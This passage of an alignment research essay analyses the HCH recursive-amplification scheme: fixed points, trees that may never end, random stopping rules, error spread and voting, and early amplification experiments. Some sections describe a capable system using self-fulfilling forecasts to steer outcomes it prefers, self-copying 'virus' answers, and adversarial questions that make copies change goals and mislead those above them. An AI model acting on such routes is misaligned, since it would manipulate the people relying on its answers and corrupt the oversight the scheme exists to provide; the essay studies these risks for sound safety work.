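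F(p) = 0.001 + 0.999p,

and the only solution is p = 1. Starting from "no idea", the chance of getting the best X is 63% at depth 1,000 and 99.3% at depth 5,000. The running tree never ends, because everyone asks the question again.

Christiano calls this approach dangerous. If the person can misjudge the comparison, a wrong answer that always looks better to them than the best answer will take over in the same way, no matter how rarely their own search produces it.

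### Ways to choose a solution

Heitzig explains why the choice matters with the example of a founder who asks an AI system how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that investors will also see the answer. If the system announces a probability of 0.1, the startup's chance of success becomes 0.1. The same is true of 0.9 and 0.8, though 0.8 is unstable. All three predictions would be accurate, so accuracy is no basis for choosing between them, yet the choice affects what happens to the company. Heitzig worries that a capable system could learn to use this choice to bring about outcomes it prefers.

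One rule for choosing a fixed point of HCH is to name a base table and take the limit as depth grows. This makes the choice explicit and matches how iterated amplification starts. But someone has to justify the base table, since it determines the answer when people copy replies or take a majority of three. The rule also gives no answer when the levels keep alternating, as they do in the malaria loop if every base answer is "no". Averaging all earlier levels would give 50/50 for both treatments, but then the definition must also specify the averaging method.

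If people may ask only well-founded questions, every base table leads to the same solution, so there is no need to choose. This is the safest rule, but it excludes some harmless loops, such as the earlier example of X, Y and Z, which still has only one solution when random answers are allowed. It also excludes the habit of asking again for the best X.

A less restrictive condition limits how strongly the person's answers can depend on the machine's. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives a theorem of this type, in which repeated retraining converges to a unique stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) describes low sensitivity as a standard requirement for convergence. Another rule adds the no-answer value to the table and takes the least solution, which leaves as many questions unanswered as possible.

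Heitzig proposes reporting a set of probabilities instead of choosing one. A reader might narrow the set to any part of it and act on that part, so the set must contain exactly the probabilities that could result across all these cases. Heitzig proves that a smallest such set always exists.

A simpler version reports a range. Under a mild assumption about how people react, the range runs from the probability with no forecast to the value that repeated forecasting would reach. If the startup's chance were 0.3 with no forecast and repeated forecasts brought it down to 0.1, the system would report a range from 0.1 to 0.3. This leaves out 0.9, even though announcing 0.9 would make the chance 0.9, so Heitzig also gives a version that includes every self-fulfilling value. Using either version in HCH would change F, because the machine would have to return sets of probabilities and the person would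 have to decide how to respond to them.

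## Running the tree until it stops, and forcing a stop with random direct answers

If we run the tree and define HCH's answer as whatever the person at the root ends up saying, we don't need to choose among fixed points or supply a base table. But this definition has to allow for trees that never end.

### Recording that no reply arrives

The no-answer value marks a question that never gets a reply. Let K₀ be the table with this value in every row, and let Kₙ be the result of applying F to K₀ n times. A person who asks a question whose row has the no-answer value stays frozen in time forever, waiting for the reply, so their own row gets the no-answer value too.

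A simpler option is to leave the no-answer value out of each row and list only real answers, with probabilities that may add up to less than 1. The missing probability is then the chance of no answer. Computer scientists call such a list a *subdistribution*. *Elton* (2026), a paper on reasoning about programs that make random choices, and *Almost-Sure Termination by Guarded Refinement* (2024) both use subdistributions to describe programs that might not stop.

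In the multiplication example, suppose a person given 51 × 5019 multiplies by hand half the time and passes the question on unchanged the other half, but keeps their other habits. If nobody makes a mistake, the chance of a correct answer at each depth is as follows.

| Question | K₀ | K₁ | K₂ | K₃ | K₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 5019 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 51 × 5019 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.9375 |
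| 351 × 5019 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 |

Each entry in Kₙ is the chance that running the tree ends with a particular answer and uses at most n levels of people, counting the top person. The question 51 × 5019 isn't well-founded, but its tree runs forever only if every copy in an endless chain passes the question on, which has zero chance of happening.

### Why the probabilities can only rise

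The formula for F as a sum over transcripts still works when some probability is missing. A person who reaches a final answer has received a real reply to everything they asked, so each transcript in the sum contains only real replies. None of the terms is negative, so raising the probability of a real answer anywhere in the table J can't lower any probability in F(J).

In K₀, every real answer has probability 0, so no real answer can have a lower probability in K₁. Applying F to both tables shows that no real answer has a lower probability in K₂ than in K₁, and the same step works at every later depth. The probabilities never fall and can't exceed 1, so each one approaches a limit. K is the table of these limits.

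K is a fixed point of F, because each term in the sum approaches its own limit from below. It is also the *least* fixed point, meaning that no other fixed point gives any real answer a lower probability. Let J be any fixed point. K₀ is nowhere higher than J, so after n applications of F, Kₙ is nowhere higher than Fⁿ(J), which is J. The limit K is therefore nowhere higher than J either.

This is a case of Kleene's fixed-point theorem. *Probabilistic unifying relations for modelling epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty* (2023) applies the theorem to loops in programs that make random choices. An older theorem by Knaster and Tarski guarantees that a least fixed point exists, and Kleene's also shows how to reach it step by step.

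Unlike the proof from Brouwer's theorem, this argument needs no limit on the length of messages or the number of consultations. In the earlier example, a person repeats a question until the machine says "yes", then answers "no". The equation had no solution when an endless wait counted as "yes", but it has exactly one if an endless wait counts as no answer. In that solution, the question has no answer.

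The tables also give bounds on the final result at every depth. At depth 4, the tree for 351 × 5019 has at least a 0.875 chance of returning the correct product. The true chance can be higher by at most 0.125, the probability still missing. *Guaranteed Bounds on Posterior Distributions of Discrete Probabilistic Programs with Loops* (2024) uses this method for ordinary programs, following each loop for a limited number of rounds and treating the unfinished runs as the possible error. If the program is certain to end, the error shrinks to zero as the number of rounds grows.

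### What happens to the loops

If everybody passes 51 × 5019 on, nobody at depth 1 receives a reply, so nobody at depth 2 does either, and so on. Every possible product therefore has probability 0 at every depth, and running the tree never produces an answer.

The liar-like question, "Will the machine answer no to this question?", also gets no answer, because the person would reverse the machine's reply but never receives one. If the probabilities of "yes" and "no" can sum to less than 1, this question has many solutions. The equation only requires the two probabilities to be equal, so they can take any value from 0 to 1/2. The 50/50 solution from the previous section is the one where they sum to 1, while running the tree leads to the one where both are 0.

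The running reading also fails to give some answers that the other readings give, as in the earlier loop of X, Y and Z. The same happens when a person always asks again for the best X, even if their own search has already found it.

### Why a readable timeout message breaks the argument

Suppose the machine sends "no reply yet" when it runs out of levels. A person who is asked "Will the machine answer no to this question?" and receives this message might reason that the machine hasn't said "no", and so answer "no". One level higher, the person receives that "no" and answers "yes". The chance of "no" then goes 0, 1, 0, 1 as depth increases, so it doesn't converge.

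The argument fails because more levels make the timeout message less likely. The "no" at depth 1 relied on a message that the person at depth 2 no longer receives. With the no-answer value, a person can't base an answer on the absence of a reply, so no answer they have already given depends on someone else not replying.

A perfect detector that sent a report exactly when no reply would ever arrive wouldn't solve this. Suppose a person passes their question on unchanged, and answers "yes" if the detector reports that no reply will come. If the report arrives, the next copy would also receive it and answer "yes", so the report is false. If no report arrives, the chain goes on forever and the detector should have sent one. Even without this paradox, no program could detect this for messages of unlimited length, because it would solve the halting problem.

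### A tree that surely ends has only one answer

If the tree for a question ends with probability 1, all three readings of HCH agree on that question. The question's row in K then sums to 1. Every other fixed point gives each answer at least as much probability as K does, and its row can't sum to more than 1, so the rows must be identical.

The limit reading gives the same result. Every entry of any base table J₀ is at least as large as the matching entry of K₀, so the same holds for Jₙ and Kₙ. In each row, Jₙ and Kₙ can therefore differ by no more than the probability still missing from that row of Kₙ, which shrinks to zero. The base table affects the answer only when the tree needs more levels than are available.

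Aldous and Bandyopadhyay (2005), in *A survey of max-type recursive distributional equations*, prove a similar theorem for random trees in which each value depends on the values below it. They bound the error at depth n by the same quantity, the chance that the tree has at least n levels below the top. *Conditioning in Probabilistic Programming* (2015) relies on the corresponding fact that a program loop that surely ends has only one fixed point.

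This extends the earlier theorem about well-founded questions, whose trees always end, to questions such as 51 × 5019 with a person who passes the question on half the time. Aldous and Bandyopadhyay's version requires only that a finite part of the tree determine the answer. Suppose a person works out 300 × 5019, then passes on an unrelated question and ignores the reply. If that question leads to an endless chain, running the tree gives no answer. But the limit and the fixed point both give 1,505,700, because the ignored reply can't change the answer.

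### Tossing a coin for every copy

The forum post with the malaria example assumes that HCH's tree ends. It supposes that HCH runs on a large but finite computer, so that with probability 1 the tree reaches people who need no help. If there is any doubt, it suggests that some safeguard could eventually hurry the person into a decision. A finite computer guarantees very little, since it can run out of memory partway through an endless chain and return nothing. Getting an answer therefore depends on the safeguards, which the post doesn't specify.

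A random safeguard is the easiest to analyse. Toss a weighted coin for each copy of the person, independently of all the others. With probability ε, the copy must answer at once without consulting anyone. Otherwise the copy can ask b subquestions. The mean number of subquestions is then

m = (1 − ε)b.

A similar coin came up in a discussion of how to train a model to approximate HCH. *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* (IDA is "iterated distillation and amplification", also called iterated amplification) describes a person who either answers a question or splits it in two. A second model, the adversary, predicts which of the two subquestions the main model would answer worse. That subquestion gets its own tree, and the main model answers the other. After reading both replies, the person either answers or asks two more subquestions.

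The post says that this "should eventually produce an answer". However, anyone who doesn't answer straight away starts at least one new tree, so if nobody ever answers straight away, the process never ends.

One commenter thought it would be better to toss a coin for each subquestion, with odds that depend on the adversary's prediction, and so explore zero, one or both of them. The commenter wanted to merge several stages of training into one, but the change also means the tree can end even if everybody splits their question.

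If the odds are the same for every subquestion, this is the random tree in IBM Research's *Ponder This Challenge* (2005). The puzzle takes an infinite tree in which every point has two branches and keeps each branch with probability p. If p is less than 1/2, the part connected to the root is certainly finite and has 1/(1 − 2p) points on average. If p is greater than 1/2, it is finite with probability ((1 − p)/p)². With p = 0.4, every tree ends, and the mean size is 5. With p = 0.6, 44% of trees end, and those also have a mean size of 5.

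### When the tree is sure to end

Let q be the chance that a tree ends when each copy either answers directly or asks exactly b subquestions. The tree ends if the top person answers directly, or if they ask b subquestions and all b smaller trees end:

q = ε + (1 − ε)qᵇ.

The equation always has the solution q = 1, and it may have a smaller one. A user of a computer science question site, orlp, ran into this problem with a short program that returns immediately half the time and otherwise calls itself between one and five times. The algebra gave two answers for the chance that the program eventually stops, about 0.684 and 1. The smaller answer is correct, so the program stops about 68.4% of the time. This is because the chance of ending within n levels starts at 0 and rises with n, but can't pass the smaller solution.

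Whether there is a smaller solution depends on m. Plotted against q, the right-hand side of the equation is a curve that bends upwards (or a straight line if b = 1), and its slope at q = 1 is m. If m is greater than 1, the curve is below the diagonal just before q = 1, so it must meet the diagonal at some smaller q. If m is at most 1, the curve stays above the diagonal until q = 1, and the tree ends with probability 1. The one exception is a person who always asks exactly one subquestion, because then m = 1 but the chain never ends.

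Mathematicians call this kind of tree a *branching process*. Level n has mⁿ people on average, so if m is less than 1, the mean size of the whole tree is

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m).

| Subquestions, b | Direct-answer probability, ε | m | Chance that the tree ends | Mean number of people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | 50.05% | infinite |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1 | 100% | infinite |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.5 | 100% | 2 |
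| 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 100% | 100 |

In the first row, a coin that stops half of all copies is far from enough to ensure that the tree ends. It is very unlikely that all ten subtrees end, so the tree rarely ends unless the top person answers directly. About 99.9% of the trees that end consist of one person. Reporting only the answers from trees that end would therefore give little more than the unaided person's opinion.

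In the second row, the mean tree size is infinite even though every tree is finite. Each level has one person on average, and adding these averages over infinitely many levels gives an infinite total. Yet 90% of these trees consist of one person, and only about 1% reach 20 levels below the top. Very rare, enormous trees make the mean infinite.

Trees with m = 1 can also take many levels to finish. *Polynomial Time Algorithms for Multi-Type Branching Processes and Stochastic Context-Free Grammars* (Etessami, Stewart and Yannakakis, 2012) gives the example x = ½x² + ½. In HCH this describes a person who answers directly half the time and otherwise asks two subquestions. The tree ends with probability 1, but each extra binary digit of precision in calculating that probability requires roughly twice as many levels. The chance of an unfinished tree falls to 1% after nearly 200 levels, and to 0.01%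 after nearly 20,000.

The same paper gives a much faster method for calculating such probabilities, even when there are many kinds of question, each with its own chances of leading to further questions. The method applies to HCH only if the replies have no effect on what a person asks next. A closer model of HCH is the *recursive Markov chain*, which *Equilibria, Fixed Points, and Complexity Classes* (2008) describes as a collection of random processes that can call each other like procedures in a program. Its probabilities of ending are also a least fixed point. But Etessami and colleagues report that even roughly approximating these probabilities is, in general, at least as hard as some long-standing open problems in numerical computing.

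A tree can run forever even if m averages below 1 across all possible questions. Suppose that nearly every question needs no help, but a hard question always leads to two more hard questions. The average is close to 0, yet a tree that starts with a hard question never ends. A few questions can also have many subquestions without preventing the tree from ending, if those subquestions rarely need help. Keeping m at or below 1 for every question, with some chance of a direct answer each time, avoids having to work out which questions lead to which.

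### How fast the base table stops mattering

When m is less than 1, F is a *contraction*, meaning it shrinks the distance between any two answer tables by at least a fixed factor. The distance between two tables is the largest difference between their probabilities for any set of answers in any row. Let J and J′ be two tables at distance d.

Imagine two people with the same question, the same coin toss and the same random choices. One consults J and the other consults J′. For each subquestion, we can draw the two replies together so that they differ with probability at most d. Until the first difference, the two people have read the same messages and behave in the same way. They ask at most b subquestions, so the chance that any reply differs is at most bd. If the coin tells them to answer directly, they ask nothing and give the same answer. The chance that their answers differ is therefore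 at most

(1 − ε) × bd = md.

The distance between F(J) and F(J′) is thus at most m times the distance between J and J′. F leaves fixed points unchanged, so the distance between any two of them can't shrink and must be zero. Banach's contraction theorem, which Aldous and Bandyopadhyay also use, shows that a fixed point exists and that applying F repeatedly to any base table converges to it. After n levels, the choice of base table can change the probability of any answer by at most mⁿ.

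With b = 10 and ε = 0.95, this bound falls below 1% at depth 7. With b = 1 and ε = 0.01, it doesn't fall below 1% until depth 459, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is the first power of 0.99 below 0.01. When m = 1, the bound never shrinks. The answer is still unique if the tree ends with probability 1, but the base table's influence may fade slowly, as in the example that needed 20,000 levels.

This proof works even with infinitely many possible answers. In an earlier example, a person asked to name a positive whole number asks the machine the same question and adds 1 to its reply. The equation for that example had no solution. Now suppose the person must answer directly with probability ε, and says 1 when they do. The only solution then gives 1 with probability ε, 2 with probability ε(1 − ε), 3 with probability ε(1 − ε)², and so on.

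The coin also gives the loops an answer, though not always a useful one. Let ε be 0.01 and suppose that the unaided person says "no" to everything:

- A person who passes a question on gets "no", from whoever in the chain first had to answer directly.
- The liar-like question gets "yes" 49.7% of the time.
- In the malaria loop, vaccines and drugs each get "yes" 49.7% of the time, so separate runs still sometimes recommend both.

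Other kinds of randomness don't guarantee a single solution. Aldous and Bandyopadhyay describe a tree in which each person adopts the majority view of three replies, then says the opposite with some small probability. If that probability is 1%, there are three solutions, in which the chance of "yes" is about 1%, 50% or 99%. Unlike a direct answer, a reversed answer depends on the replies below it, so it carries the influence of the base table upwards.

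If the person takes the majority of three replies to the same question, any ε above 2/3 guarantees a contraction. With ε = 0.7 and an unaided person who says "yes" 51% of the time, the probability of a "yes" is 51.3% whatever the base table, instead of near certainty.

### The price of a guaranteed ending

Making m less than 1 keeps trees small on average, but if b = 10, this requires ε above 0.9, so the top person answers without help more than 90% of the time. Exempting the top person from the coin helps a little. With ε = 0.95 for everybody else, the mean size rises from 2 people to 21, but each of the ten subquestions still has a 95% chance of being answered directly.

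For trees to average as many people as Christiano's ten-level tree, which has more than a billion, a constant ε would have to be about 0.90000000009. At least nine trees in ten would still contain only one person, and a few gigantic trees would contain nearly all the other people, so the average would be misleading. Nobody could sensibly plan a large piece of work around such a tree.

Long chains without branches are less affected, since b = 1 allows a small ε, but a random direct answer can still interrupt them. Suppose a person simulates a computer one step at a time and the calculation takes 1,000 steps. With ε = 0.01, the chain reaches its starting point without an interruption only about 4 times in 100,000. Without the random direct answers, the chain would have stopped on its own and given the right answer. A constant ε therefore makes HCH well defined for every question, but it spoils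 the answers to many questions that were already well-founded.

### Letting the direct-answer probability rise with depth

The top of the tree can grow freely if the coin becomes strict enough lower down. Let εₖ be the direct-answer probability k levels below the top, where the top person is at level 0. If everybody who can consult the machine asks b subquestions, the average number of people at level n is

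b(1 − ε₀) × b(1 − ε₁) × … × b(1 − εₙ₋₁).

A tree ends with probability 1 if these averages have a finite sum. The early factors can be any finite size, as long as the later ones all stay below some fixed number less than 1.

For example, everyone at levels 0 to 8 could ask ten subquestions, with ε set to 0.95 from level 9 onwards. The first nine levels contain 111,111,111 people. Level 9 has a billion people, and each of them starts a tree with a mean size of 2. The total is about 2.1 billion people on average, and the top person always has nine full levels of help. Setting ε to 1 from level 9 would give the same fixed limit as in the ten-level tree.

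The probability can also rise gradually with depth. With b = 10 and εₖ = k/(k + 1), the top person never has to answer directly, people one level down do so half the time, and people two levels down do so two-thirds of the time. Level n has an average of 10ⁿ/n! people. The average total is e¹⁰, or about 22,026, and the largest levels are 9 and 10, with about 2,756 people each. The tree is about a thousand times larger than one with ε = 0.95 throughout, even if the top person in that tree is also exempt from answering directly.

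Uniqueness also still holds, although the early levels no longer bring tables closer together. The first few levels at the top can each multiply a difference between two base tables by up to ten, but much smaller factors lower down have already reduced that difference. In the gradual example, the base table can change the top answer's probabilities by at most 10ⁿ/n! at depth n, and this bound falls below 1% at depth 30.

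As with the earlier counters, the level has to be part of the question for a single map F to apply. Copies near the top then give better-supported answers than those near the bottom. The designer also has to decide where the strict levels begin. Starting them too early interrupts useful work, but if they start too late, the tree may be too large to run even though it is certain to end.

### Christiano's 1% rule has another purpose

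*Implementing our considered judgment* contains a rule that looks similar to the coin. Each time the system has to answer a question, it asks Christiano for help with probability 1%, and otherwise predicts what he would have said. The rule is meant to save him work, and he notes that similar tricks could save him more.

The 99% case isn't a direct answer in the sense of ε. The algorithm predicts the answer that Christiano would give *with* the machine's help, so a perfect prediction still satisfies J = F(J). If U is the table of the unaided person's answers, a coin with probability ε changes the equation to

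J = εU + (1 − ε)F(J).

If everybody passes 51 × 5019 on unchanged, any answer remains a solution under Christiano's rule, but with the coin the only solution is the unaided person's answer.

Christiano's system has no growing tree to stop, because each consultation of J while he answers a training question takes a single call to the prediction algorithm and doesn't start another copy of him. If each consultation also had a 1% chance of summoning him, whether the work ended would depend on how many consultations he made. At 50 per question, each session would start half a new session on average, and the work would surely end. At 200, each session would start two more on average, and he might never finish.

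## Stable bad answers and the spread of errors in deep trees

Even when a tree has exactly one possible answer, the quality of that answer depends on how people use the replies they read. In a deep tree, both good work and mistakes have many chances to spread.

### An answer that copies itself

*Implementing our considered judgment* describes an extreme case, a "virus" V. Anyone who gets V as a reply answers their own question with V. If this worked for every question, a table with V in every row would be a fixed point.

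Christiano thought this unlikely. It isn't clear that any message has such power, and people answer some questions without consulting the machine, so they would never see V. But he added that harmful effects might spread through a network of related questions even if V couldn't copy itself perfectly.

His main defence is that a person can ask the machine, before each step, whether that step might introduce an error. They can also run the same check in several ways, or ask whether reading a certain answer could lead them to make a mistake.

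His fallback, asking only well-founded questions, rules out a V that survives only because the machine already returns it. V can then appear only if some copy writes it unprompted, which could easily happen in a large tree. Suppose each of the 1,111,111,111 people in the ten-level tree has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing V, and everyone who reads V passes it on. The top answer is then V 67% of the time.

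If readers reject V half the time, this falls to about 0.24%. Each person reads ten replies, so V becomes more common from one level to the next if readers pass it on more than one time in ten. To keep V from spreading, readers have to reject it more often when they ask more subquestions, though they don't have to reject it every time.

### Searches that nobody supervises

The earlier habit of asking "What is the best X?" while already searching for the best X is dangerous because the search then happens through the requirement that the table be consistent, and nobody oversees that search. Christiano calls this "the implicit optimization power of a fixed point computation".

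The forum post with the malaria example illustrates the danger with a story about a boy who can send notes back in time. To factor 181,429, he plans to read a note from his future self and multiply the two numbers on it. If the product is right, he will send the same numbers back; otherwise, he will send the next pair. The only consistent note seems to be one with the factors, 397 and 457. Instead, he finds a note telling him not to mess with time, which frightens him into sending back the same warning.

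A person in HCH could follow the boy's rule, using the machine's reply as the note. Starting from a blank reply and working through pairs of odd numbers from 101 to 997, depth-n HCH finds the factors at depth 66,631, and each person does at most one multiplication. The warning is also a fixed point if the person reacts to it as the boy did, but adding levels doesn't produce the warning unless someone writes it first.

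*Closed Timelike Curves Make Quantum and Classical Computing Equivalent* (Aaronson and Watrous, 2008) shows that requiring consistency can make computers much more powerful. If loops in time existed and nature had to supply a fixed point for each one, both ordinary and quantum computers could solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

In the search for the best X, a flawed answer that everyone judges to be better than the best X eventually replaces it, but this can take many levels. Suppose each person's search finds the best X one time in a thousand and the flawed answer one time in a million. If the base table contains only "no idea", the chance of getting each answer changes with depth as follows.

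| Depth | Best X | Flawed answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1% |
| 100,000 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 37% | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

Stopping at 10,000 levels would give a far better result than the limit, but whoever chooses the depth would need to know roughly how common such flawed answers are.

### Attractors in questions and answers

The malaria post expresses more concern about looser patterns than about exact copies. An *attractor* is a set containing a small fraction of all possible messages, such that a person who receives one message from the set tends to send another from the same set.

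Attractors can form as questions pass down the tree. A person's first subquestion depends only on the question they received, because no replies have arrived yet, so the chain of first subquestions comes from applying one function repeatedly. If the tree ends, this chain must reach someone who asks nothing, but it can follow a pattern on the way. In the post's example, people who read very sad text write very sad subquestions, so everyone along that path works in the same mood, even if the tree ends.

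Answers travelling up the tree are harder to analyse because they depend on the question as well as the replies. The post therefore allows for attractors that are very likely, but not certain, to survive each level. A pattern with a 1% chance of disappearing at each level lasts 100 levels on average. If the chance of disappearing is instead 1/4 at the first level, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on, the pattern has a 50% chance of lasting forever.

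The most durable attractors can recover from copying errors. Someone who reads a weak version of a mood or a way of framing a problem, for example, may write a stronger one. A sequence of flashing lights that brainwashed people into passing it on would be fragile, because a small copying error could break it.

Suppose an engineered message has a 99% chance of surviving each level but never returns once lost. After 500 levels, it has a 0.7% chance of still being there. Suppose instead that a habit of thought disappears 10% of the time at each level, but reappears 30% of the time when it was absent from the level below. Within about ten levels, the chance that it is present settles near 75%, whatever the base table. For this reason, the author expected the strongest attractors to look like exaggerated versions of ordinary human behaviour, such as sharing a very funny joke or a seductive conspiracy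 theory.

The habit in this example has only one long-run frequency, so attractors don't require multiple solutions. The author treated multiple solutions as a separate problem that finite trees mostly avoid, but a finite tree can still be deep enough for an attractor to take hold. The answers then get worse because the patterns that last are those that suit human psychology, and these may not reflect good reasoning.

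### Evidence from language models

The author wondered whether anyone had data on how moods spread in a game of telephone. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) has such data for language models. Each model in a chain received the previous model's text and wrote its own for the next. Biases too small to matter in a single text could grow along the chain, and texts were drawn more strongly toward particular levels of toxicity than toward particular lengths. These chains resemble a line of people in weak HCH, although the models were passing on texts rather than solving a problem.

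In another experiment, described in *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, two copies of a model talked to each other for 30 turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 drifted towards designing systems and procedures. When the instructions banned frameworks and decision trees, the conversation started normally, but by turn 22 the copies had produced a branching decision procedure. When the experimenter also told them to talk about climbing, they stayed on the subject in all three runs, though they became very technical. Two versions of another model, OLMo, had no single attractor.

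The copies in this experiment held a continuing conversation, which people in weak HCH can't do. The climbing runs also suggest that a definite task weakens the drift, and every copy in HCH has a question to answer. Still, the failed ban is a reason to doubt that telling people to avoid a habit will be enough.

### Whether ordinary research has the same flaws

In the comments on the malaria post, one reader argued that if attractors would ruin the work of an imitation of human researchers, they would also ruin the researchers' own work. So if people could plausibly work out how to align AI, a sufficiently reliable imitation of them with more time should manage it too. The reader accepted that this argument could fail if the imitation differed from real research in some important way, for example because each copy has only two weeks to think.

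The author agreed that people also drift into attractors over their lives, but saw three differences in HCH. All the copies are the same person, so they share the same weaknesses. They can pass on only a short message, whereas a researcher's future self inherits all the researcher's memories. And each copy is supposed to send back an answer, even if half-formed thoughts would be more useful.

The reader replied that the people in the tree can decide what counts as an answer. For example, someone could ask for the most useful thoughts that N rounds of work can produce. The person who receives this question would ask for the results of N − 1 rounds, study them and spend the remaining time improving them. A group of researchers posting on a forum could also replace the single person. Using a group seems the more valuable change, because people with different habits are more likely to interrupt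 a pattern that one person would keep repeating.

Another commenter thought malicious messages were probably a smaller problem than ordinary incompetence, because HCH is essentially a giant bureaucracy and people are bad at running those.

### Questions that change a person's goals

In a paper on the same forum, a philosophy student examined *adversarial questions*, which could make a copy change its goals and start misleading the people above it. Examples include a persuasive ideology, a credible threat, and a strange string of text found by a computer search. The student proposed a rulebook that bans unrestricted computer searches and lets people refuse dangerous questions. The student also suggested having extra copies check other people's work and limiting messages to about six common words, but accepted that these measures would make HCH slower and leave some questions unanswered.

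One commenter replied that a short message only has to make the reader ask another question, because the persuasion can continue from there. The commenter also doubted that choosing an honest person would be enough, because someone with HCH's resources might find reasons to mislead others that would never arise in ordinary life.

A second commenter worried that outsiders could use their own AI systems to find a message that looks harmless but leads a copy inside HCH to write an adversarial question. The student answered that HCH would do its research before AI-assisted adversaries had access to it.

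The malaria post's author thought the word "adversarial" was misleading. Inputs that only a powerful search could find probably won't turn up unless someone is searching for them. Attractors can arise without an adversary because people's own habits lead to them, although they are easier to remove than such inputs by changing the set-up. The student agreed, and said the paper was written with flashing lights and their text equivalents in mind.

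### Voting among three copies

A wrong "yes" fits within any message limit, so people also need a way to correct ordinary mistakes. Christiano compared this with computing on unreliable equipment, where the crucial question is whether error correction introduces more errors than it removes. His intuition was that careful people could remove errors faster than they introduced them.

John von Neumann analysed unreliable equipment in his 1952 lectures, *Probabilistic Logics*. His simplest model matches the earlier tree in which each person takes the majority of three replies but sometimes reports the opposite. Let η be the chance of this slip. If each reply is wrong with probability x, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³. The person's answer is wrong if they report a wrong majority faithfully or reverse a correct one, so the error rate one level up is

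η + (1 − 2η)(3x² − 2x³).

An error rate of 1/2 always stays the same. The other solutions are

x = ½(1 ± √((1 − 6η)/(1 − 2η))).

If η is less than 1/6, the error rate has two stable values, one on each side of 1/2. At η = 0.05, they are 5.9% and 94.1%. If η is 1/6 or more, 1/2 is the only solution. The table shows the error rate at different depths.

| Depth | η = 0.05, base 40% wrong | η = 0.05, base 60% wrong | η = 0.2, base always right | η = 0.2, base always wrong |
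|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% | 0% | 100% |
| 1 | 36.7% | 63.3% | 20% | 80% |
| 2 | 32.4% | 67.6% | 26.2% | 73.8% |
| 5 | 15.6% | 84.4% | 35.4% | 64.6% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 94.0% | 42.1% | 57.9% |
| 50 | 5.9% | 94.1% | 49.9% | 50.1% |

At η = 0.2, the only fixed point is useless because the top answer is no better than a coin toss. At η = 0.05, information from the base table survives at any depth. The formula is symmetrical, so voting preserves wrong answers as well as right ones. This is a particular problem in HCH because most copies are likely to share a misconception that one of them has, which puts the base error rate above one half.

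No other way of combining the three replies would raise the 1/6 limit. Makur, Mossel and Polyanskiy (2018), in *Broadcasting on Random Directed Acyclic Graphs*, report a proof by Hajek and Weller that reliable computation is impossible at or above this error rate if each component has three inputs and each result goes to only one other component. Weak HCH has this structure when everyone asks for three yes/no replies. Asking for more replies does raise the limit, to 23.3% with five and 38.5% with 29, by the formula in the same paper.

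Makur and colleagues also studied networks in which components share results. Each component takes its inputs at random from the layer below, and the layers need to grow only in proportion to the logarithm of the depth. This suggests a way to save answers in HCH without making votes useless. For each question at each level, the system could save a pool of separately produced answers, rather than just one, and draw three at random for each vote.

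### When every subquestion matters

The three-copy model only preserves an answer, whereas most people in HCH combine replies to different questions. Suppose each person makes a mistake 0.5% of the time, and everyone above the bottom level asks ten subquestions and needs all ten replies to be right. Without voting, the top answer is right only if nobody in the tree makes a mistake. A tree with two levels below the top has 111 people, and its top answer has a 57% chance of being right. Adding a third level raises the number of people to 1,111 and lowers the chance to 0.4%.

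Now suppose each person asks every subquestion three times and takes the majority. If each reply is wrong with probability x, the error rate one level up is at most

η + 10 × 3x².

With η = 0.005 and a base error rate of 0.5%, the error rate stays below 0.62% at every depth. But each person now asks 30 questions, which uses up all of Ought's 15 minutes. By this bound, errors stay under control only if η is at most 1/120, about 0.8%. Von Neumann found a similar limit, 0.73%, for his method of building reliable networks from unreliable three-input components.

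A forum proposal for approximating HCH with an imperfect predictor also relies on majority votes to stop local errors from spreading. The predictor has incomplete information about the person, so each call produces a slightly different version of them, and their favourite colour may differ between two calls. Voting can remove errors caused by these random differences, but not a mistake that the predictor makes every time.

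*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) applies voting to a long series of small steps. For each step, the system samples answers from a language model until one leads by a set number of votes. If each vote is right 90% of the time and the wrong votes all agree, a lead of eight votes picks the wrong answer about once in 43 million steps. A million steps then have about a 98% chance of all being right. The error rate can fall this low because a program counts the votes without making mistakes. A person in HCH could use a program to count replies in the same way.

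A simple vote works only when right answers match. *Reliability amplification* gives the example of a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, all equally likely. Three copies will rarely choose the same answer, so a simple vote can't single out the bad one. *Reliability amplification* proposes that the copies discuss their suggestions and vote for every one they approve of. This helps only if careful copies can recognise a good answer better than chance, and it fails if the copy that has gone wrong is much more persuasive than the others.

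## Experiments with limited recursion

Researchers have tested several systems in which a person, program or language model hands parts of a task to copies of itself, nearly always with a low limit on the number of levels. These systems differ from HCH because the copies are imperfect, often get different instructions and can usually run code or search the web. Results from a few levels can't show what an unbounded tree would do, but they are relevant to questions about depth, loops, errors and cost.

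### Early work with programs and people

Christiano and colleagues tried iterated amplification on five small computing tasks. In one, the model had to work out where an item ends up after up to 63 repetitions of the same shuffle. The hand-written program that stood in for a person split 2k shuffles into k shuffles followed by k more. The recursion ended at *primitive questions*, which the program could look up, such as where a single shuffle sends an item. The program could answer questions about two or three shuffles from these lookups, without the model's help. A question about 32 or more shuffles had height 4, meaning that there were four levels of subquestions for the model to answer.

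The model learned all five tasks almost as fast as a model trained on correct answers. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the program per task, whereas ordinary training took tens of millions of correct answers. Errors built up with depth. On the shuffling task, the program and model together were slightly less accurate at each depth than the model alone was one level down, because each right answer required several right answers from the level below. The questions determined the depth of recursion, and the experimenters didn't compare different depth limits.

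One of the five tasks, finding the first step on the shortest route from x to y, contained a loop because the program queried the model with that same question. The program then either queried the model again or picked a random neighbour of x, and kept whichever suggestion seemed closer to y. As with asking again for the best X, running the whole tree would never end. Training doesn't run the whole tree, and it worked here because the random neighbours kept supplying new candidates and the program could check that a suggestion was next to x.

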